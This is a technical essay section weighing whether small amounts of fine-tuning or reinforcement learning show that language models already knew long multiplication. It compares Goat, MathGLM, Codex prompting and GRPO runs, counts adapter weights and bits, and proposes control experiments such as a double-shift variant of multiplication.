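Pre-training copies of a large model on text with a known number of worked multiplications would be expensive. A less expensive way to estimate what a model could already do is to measure how much extra training it needed. The argument is that if a few examples or a small change to the weights is enough, the skill was probably there before.

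The table compares the amounts of training in the main experiments. Accuracy is exact match, and sizes such as 5 × 5 give the number of digits in each factor.

| Experiment | Examples | Weights trained | Compute or cost | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with the detailed prompt | 2 worked problems | None | No training | 5.5% with a simpler prompt | 79.7% on 7-digit answers |
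| Goat | About 1 million, over four operations | About 67 million | One 24 GB graphics card, total time not reported | Not reported | 96.7% on 5 × 5 |
| MathGLM | About 50 million records | 2 billion (all) | 20,000 updates in the second phase alone | Random weights | 89.9% on 5 × 5, answering directly |
| Best network in *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers* | Apparently 128,000 | All | 2,000 updates | Random weights | 99.9% on 5 × 5, answering directly |
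| Tattersall's adaptive GRPO run | 10,000 to 12,000 problems, eight attempts at each | 148 million | 24 hours on one graphics card | 0% on 5 × 5 | 69% on 5 × 5 |
| Network that saw 25% worked examples, then GRPO | 808,000 problems before GRPO | 124 million (all) | 21 to 38 hours, then about 3.5 hours of GRPO | Near 0% before GRPO, greedy | About 100% on 5 × 5 |

TinyZero is missing because its project page gives no accuracy for multiplication.

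How the experiments rank by amount of training depends on the unit. Tattersall used about 1% as many problems as Liu and Low but trained more than twice as many weights. The two may have used similar amounts of text. Tattersall's eight attempts at each of 12,000 problems, at up to 1,024 tokens per attempt, total at most 98 million tokens. Liu and Low's million examples total about 100 million tokens if they average 100 tokens each.

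The last row shows that a small amount of training can be misleading when we don't know what came before it. The GRPO stage was short because the network had already spent at least 21 hours learning the steps. The contrast is greater for parity in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*. Training on text used 256 new sequences per update for 50,000 updates, or 12.8 million in all. GRPO used 64 per update, so a hundred updates would have added 0.05% to that total. Here the small second stage did bring out an existing skill, but we know this from the training data, not from the size of the stage.

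### Goat's 67 million trained weights

Liu and Low added LoRA matrices of rank 64 to four weight matrices in every layer of LLaMA-7B, the ones that attention uses for its queries, keys, values and output. Each has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, and the model has 32 layers. The count is therefore:

- 2 × 64 × 4,096 = 524,288 added weights for each matrix;
- 4 × 524,288 = 2,097,152 for each layer;
- 32 × 2,097,152 = 67,108,864 for the whole model.

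The 67 million trained weights are about 1% of LLaMA's 6.7 billion, but more than six times as many as NanoGPT has in total, and NanoGPT learned 3-digit addition starting from random weights. A network's capacity to learn something new depends on how many weights can change, and the billions of fixed weights around them don't reduce it.

Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Many Bits Can an Adapter Write?*, measured how much of its training data a LoRA adapter memorises. It memorised about two bits per trained weight, well below the figure for a whole model, though the amount doesn't depend only on the number of weights. At two bits per weight, Goat's adapter could hold about 134 million bits, or 17 megabytes. We don't know how much of that capacity the training used, but the adapter had room for a great deal of new material.

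### Training a hundred weights

Much smaller changes can have large effects. Donoway also led *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, which tried to find the smallest number of weights that fine-tuning has to change. It trained a few randomly chosen weights and left the rest fixed. In *Sparsity May Be All You Need*, Rios, Dognin and colleagues (2025) proposed a similar method as a simple alternative to LoRA, though they aimed to make fine-tuning more efficient.

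The paper scores each run by how much it recovers of the performance gap between the pre-trained model and the same model after full fine-tuning. Training only 10 to 100 weights recovered up to half of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. If a model scored 10% before fine-tuning and 90% after full fine-tuning, recovering half of the gap would raise its score to 50%, and recovering 95% would raise it to 86%.

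A logistic curve fits the relationship between the number of weights and the share of the gap recovered. For example, with the number of weights on a logarithmic scale, a curve through 50% at 100 weights and 95% at 10,000 would pass through 81% at 1,000. The paper's explanation is that each trained weight helps to encode which parts of the model's existing knowledge a task needs. According to the abstract, the pattern holds across task formats, subjects, model families and model sizes, including for reasoning models. The abstract doesn't mention arithmetic, but *Bits That Count*, which measures bits instead of weights, included it along with reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning.

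Goat's adapter has about 6,700 times as many weights as the 10,000 that were enough for most of those gains. But nobody has reported whether 10,000 would have been enough for Goat, so we know how many weights Liu and Low chose to train, but not how many were needed. The random-weight method could easily test this. If training 100 of LLaMA's weights on Goat's examples brought it halfway to Goat's accuracy, a latent skill would look much more likely.

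The number of weights needed also depends on the training method. *用13个参数学习推理* (2026), whose title means "learning to reason with 13 parameters", describes a form of LoRA that can train as few as one weight. Training 13 weights (26 bytes) with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. With 10,000 weights it reached 95%. Supervised fine-tuning with equally small updates hardly improved the model, even on the training problems. The paper's explanation is that each update carries more useful information in reinforcement learning.

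Qwen could already solve three-quarters of the GSM8K problems, so this training clearly made a skill it already showed more reliable. The long multiplication runs in the table all trained far more weights, and most of their starting models were much less accurate at their task.

### Measuring the amount in bits

Counting bits can help compare runs that train different numbers of weights. Donoway and colleagues divide excess description length, the information a model absorbs from its training examples, by the number of trained weights. They report that small adapters did worse than full fine-tuning above about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per weight when the skill was latent, and above a threshold of more than 1 bit per weight when training had to teach it. The experiments used Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and TinyStories models with 1 to 14 billion weights, and the tasks included arithmetic.

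The limit is lower for a latent skill, but this doesn't mean that eliciting the skill takes a larger adapter, because the total information absorbed is also much smaller. Donoway and colleagues treat the limits as observations and say that their theoretical basis is still an open question.

Goat's adapter is too large for this test to show much. The final answers in its training data have at most about 17 digits, or 56 bits each for a model that starts by guessing every digit at random. Even if the model learned nothing until the last of a million examples, it would have absorbed at most 56 million bits from the answers, or 0.84 per trained weight. It could therefore have learned arithmetic entirely from the examples and stayed below one bit per weight. A rank-1 adapter would have about a million weights, so the same total would exceed 50 bits per weight. Retraining Goat at several low ranks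 and comparing each version with full fine-tuning would show where the limit lies.

A mixed dataset makes the total harder to interpret. Donoway and colleagues point out that learning a rule for only some of the problems lowers the average loss in proportion to how common those problems are. A rule that lowered the loss by 30 bits on every long multiplication would lower the average by only 3 bits if long multiplications made up a tenth of the data. Goat's examples cover four operations, so neither the million examples nor the total number of bits measures how much training was needed to learn multiplication.

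Another test for teaching is whether correct answers from outside help a model more than its own answers do. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares fine-tuning on correct labels with repeated fine-tuning on the model's own labels. With about 2,000 examples, the model's own labels produced 91% to 99% as much improvement as correct labels. With about 30,000, the advantage of correct labels was larger. According to the post, this suggests that larger runs probably teach the model something new.

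By that standard, a million examples are well into the range where teaching is likely. But the range could be different for multiplication, and the extra correct labels could also have made an existing skill more reliable. Researchers could easily repeat the comparison by fine-tuning LLaMA on unchecked worked multiplications that it had written itself and measuring how far it fell short of Goat as the dataset grew.

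### A short algorithm can be a short lesson

There is a more basic problem with using the amount of training as evidence. Long multiplication is easy to describe:

```
Multiply the first number by each digit of the second, from right
to left. Add no zeros to the first result, one to the next, and so
on. Then add the results.
```

These instructions have 158 characters, which take 1,264 bits as plain text. At two bits per weight, Goat's adapter could store them about 100,000 times. Reinforcement learning never shows the model a solution, but it can also supply more than 1,264 bits. Each right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit, so eight attempts at each of 12,000 problems give up to 96,000 bits. The rewards don't spell out the instructions, but the number of bits doesn't rule out that the model learned the method from them.

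A small amount of training doesn't clearly show whether a model was taught long multiplication or already knew it, because a complete lesson would also be small. The amount would be better evidence for a skill that takes longer to describe. Suppose a model had to translate 10,000 words from another language, and each word could have any of 10,000 meanings. Specifying the vocabulary alone would take about 13 bits per word, or 130,000 bits in all. Fifty sentences of twenty words contain at most 1,000 different words, so a model that translated well after fine-tuning on them must already have known most of the vocabulary.

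This objection depends on what a model learns being about as short as the school method. *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* argues instead that language models don't learn the multiplication algorithm at all. In its account, they first learn easy shortcuts that depend on few tokens, then add more complicated ones as training continues. A large collection of shortcuts could take far more bits to describe than three sentences. If so, success after very little training would be better evidence that most of the collection was already in the model.

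The account fits direct answers better than written steps. A model that writes out its steps can follow the same short routine for every problem and needs shortcuts only within a step, such as 4429 × 7. The objection is therefore strongest for Goat and for Codex's prompt, where the examples set out the routine, and weaker for MathGLM.

### What a short lesson leaves out

The best reply to the short-algorithm objection is that a short lesson works only if the learner already has the component skills. The three sentences above would be useless to a network with random weights, because they assume a reader who understands English and can multiply single digits, add and copy. On this view, if a small amount of training is enough, we can infer that the model already had the component skills, but not much about whether it had the whole method.

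Two worked problems of the size Zhou and colleagues used in Codex's prompt contain at most about twenty of the hundred single-digit products. Codex then multiplied numbers with other digits, so most of its knowledge of the products must have come from pre-training.

The same reasoning gives a rough limit for fine-tuning. A 4-digit by 4-digit problem uses 16 digit products, and covering all hundred takes about 519 random draws on average, or about 32 problems. The true number is somewhat higher because the same digits recur within a problem. A model that learned to multiply from ten worked problems would therefore have learned many of the products before fine-tuning, unless it could work out the missing ones from the others. In a thousand problems, each product would appear about 160 times, so success after that much training would not show what the model had learned earlier.

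Experiments on other reasoning tasks also support the reply. In *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, training on 29 solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 was enough to recover much of the reasoning performance of a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion weights. A LoRA adapter of rank 1 also worked well on this model. Versions with 1.5 and 7 billion weights improved only slightly or got worse after training on the same solutions, so the difference must come from the models. The largest model may already have had more of the necessary parts, or it may learn faster from any set of examples. The comparison doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

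The smaller models got better at predicting solutions they hadn't trained on, even though their own answers improved little or not at all. They had apparently picked up the style of the solutions but not how to multiply. A measure of absorbed information that scored the whole text would count this improvement in prediction as learning, which is one more reason to score only the answers.

But the reply has a weakness, because the parts of multiplication also have short descriptions. A table of the 100 single-digit products, with two digits for each, takes about 664 bits, roughly half as many as the instructions. The rules for adding two digits and a carry take no more than that. So the length of the description doesn't show that the parts must have come from pre-training. We have to look at how much practice a network without them needs.

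Learning arithmetic from scratch takes less training than one might expect. NanoGPT learned addition from 1,000 detailed examples, and a network with random initial weights apparently learned 5-digit multiplication from 128,000 problems, about an eighth of the million examples used to train Goat. The size of Goat's training set therefore doesn't show that LLaMA could multiply even single digits before the fine-tuning, though other evidence makes it very likely that it could.

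Only very small amounts of training avoid this problem. An update of 13 weights at 16 bits each holds 208 bits, which is too few to store the three sentences as plain text but enough for "Use long multiplication.", which takes 192. If an update of that size took a model from near zero to high accuracy on 5-digit problems, the model must already have had nearly everything it needed. But a model that knew a lot of mathematics might reconstruct the method from a hint much shorter than the full instructions. The result would therefore be strong evidence that the model already had the component skills, but only moderately strong evidence that it already had the complete method.

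### Comparisons that would make the amount informative

The number of examples one model needs is informative mainly when compared with the number another learner needs for the same lesson.

Goat lacks a control trained from random weights, which would show how much training the same network needs without pretraining. Researchers should count updates as well as examples, since one network may need fewer examples only because it trains on each one hundreds of times.

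Even if LLaMA needed far fewer examples than the random network, that wouldn't show what pre-training had supplied. Comparing snapshots of the same model from throughout pre-training could help, and some developers publish these, as EleutherAI did for its Pythia models. Researchers could fine-tune each snapshot on the same worked multiplications and record how many examples it needed to reach, say, 90% accuracy. Before fine-tuning, they could also test each snapshot on digit products, addition and copying, and sample its attempts at whole problems.

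Suppose the number of training examples needed fell from 100,000 to 1,000 around the time the snapshots became reliable at single-digit products. The drop would probably be due to the snapshots already being able to do parts of the method. If the number fell again, from 1,000 to 5, once some of the sampled attempts contained correct worked multiplications, the later snapshots would probably already have the whole method. Pythia isn't ideal for this test because it splits numbers irregularly, but putting spaces between the digits would avoid that problem.

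Later snapshots may also learn any new task faster, whether or not it involves arithmetic. To allow for this, researchers need an operation that is as long as multiplication but that no model can have met. One possibility is to shift each partial product by two places instead of one:

```
397 and 4429
7 × 4429, no zeros:    31003
9 × 4429, two zeros:   3986100
3 × 4429, four zeros:  132870000
Total:                 136887103
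```

This version uses the same digit products and additions as ordinary long multiplication, and its instructions aren't any longer. In Goat's layout, only the splitting would change, with 397 becoming 30000 + 900 + 7 instead of 300 + 90 + 7. A harder version could keep the usual shifts but replace the digit products with a hundred invented values, so the model would have to learn the table from the examples.

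If a pre-trained model learned the double shift about as quickly as ordinary multiplication, but needed many more examples for the invented table, its advantage would come from knowing the parts, and fine-tuning would have taught it how to combine them. If it learned ordinary multiplication from five examples but needed a thousand for the double shift, it probably already knew the whole method. The pre-teaching experiment that Donoway and colleagues preview uses similar logic, comparing how much training the same task takes with and without a related skill.

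A model trained to shift by one place might have to unlearn this before it could shift by two, which could distort the result. Davinci seems to have had this problem with unfamiliar ways of writing subtraction. Replacing "×" with a new symbol would reduce the interference. Training randomly initialized networks on both operations, with answers of equal length, would show whether one is inherently harder to learn. Any remaining difference in the pre-trained model would then be much better evidence of what it had already learned than the number of examples in Goat's training set or the number of weights in its adapter.
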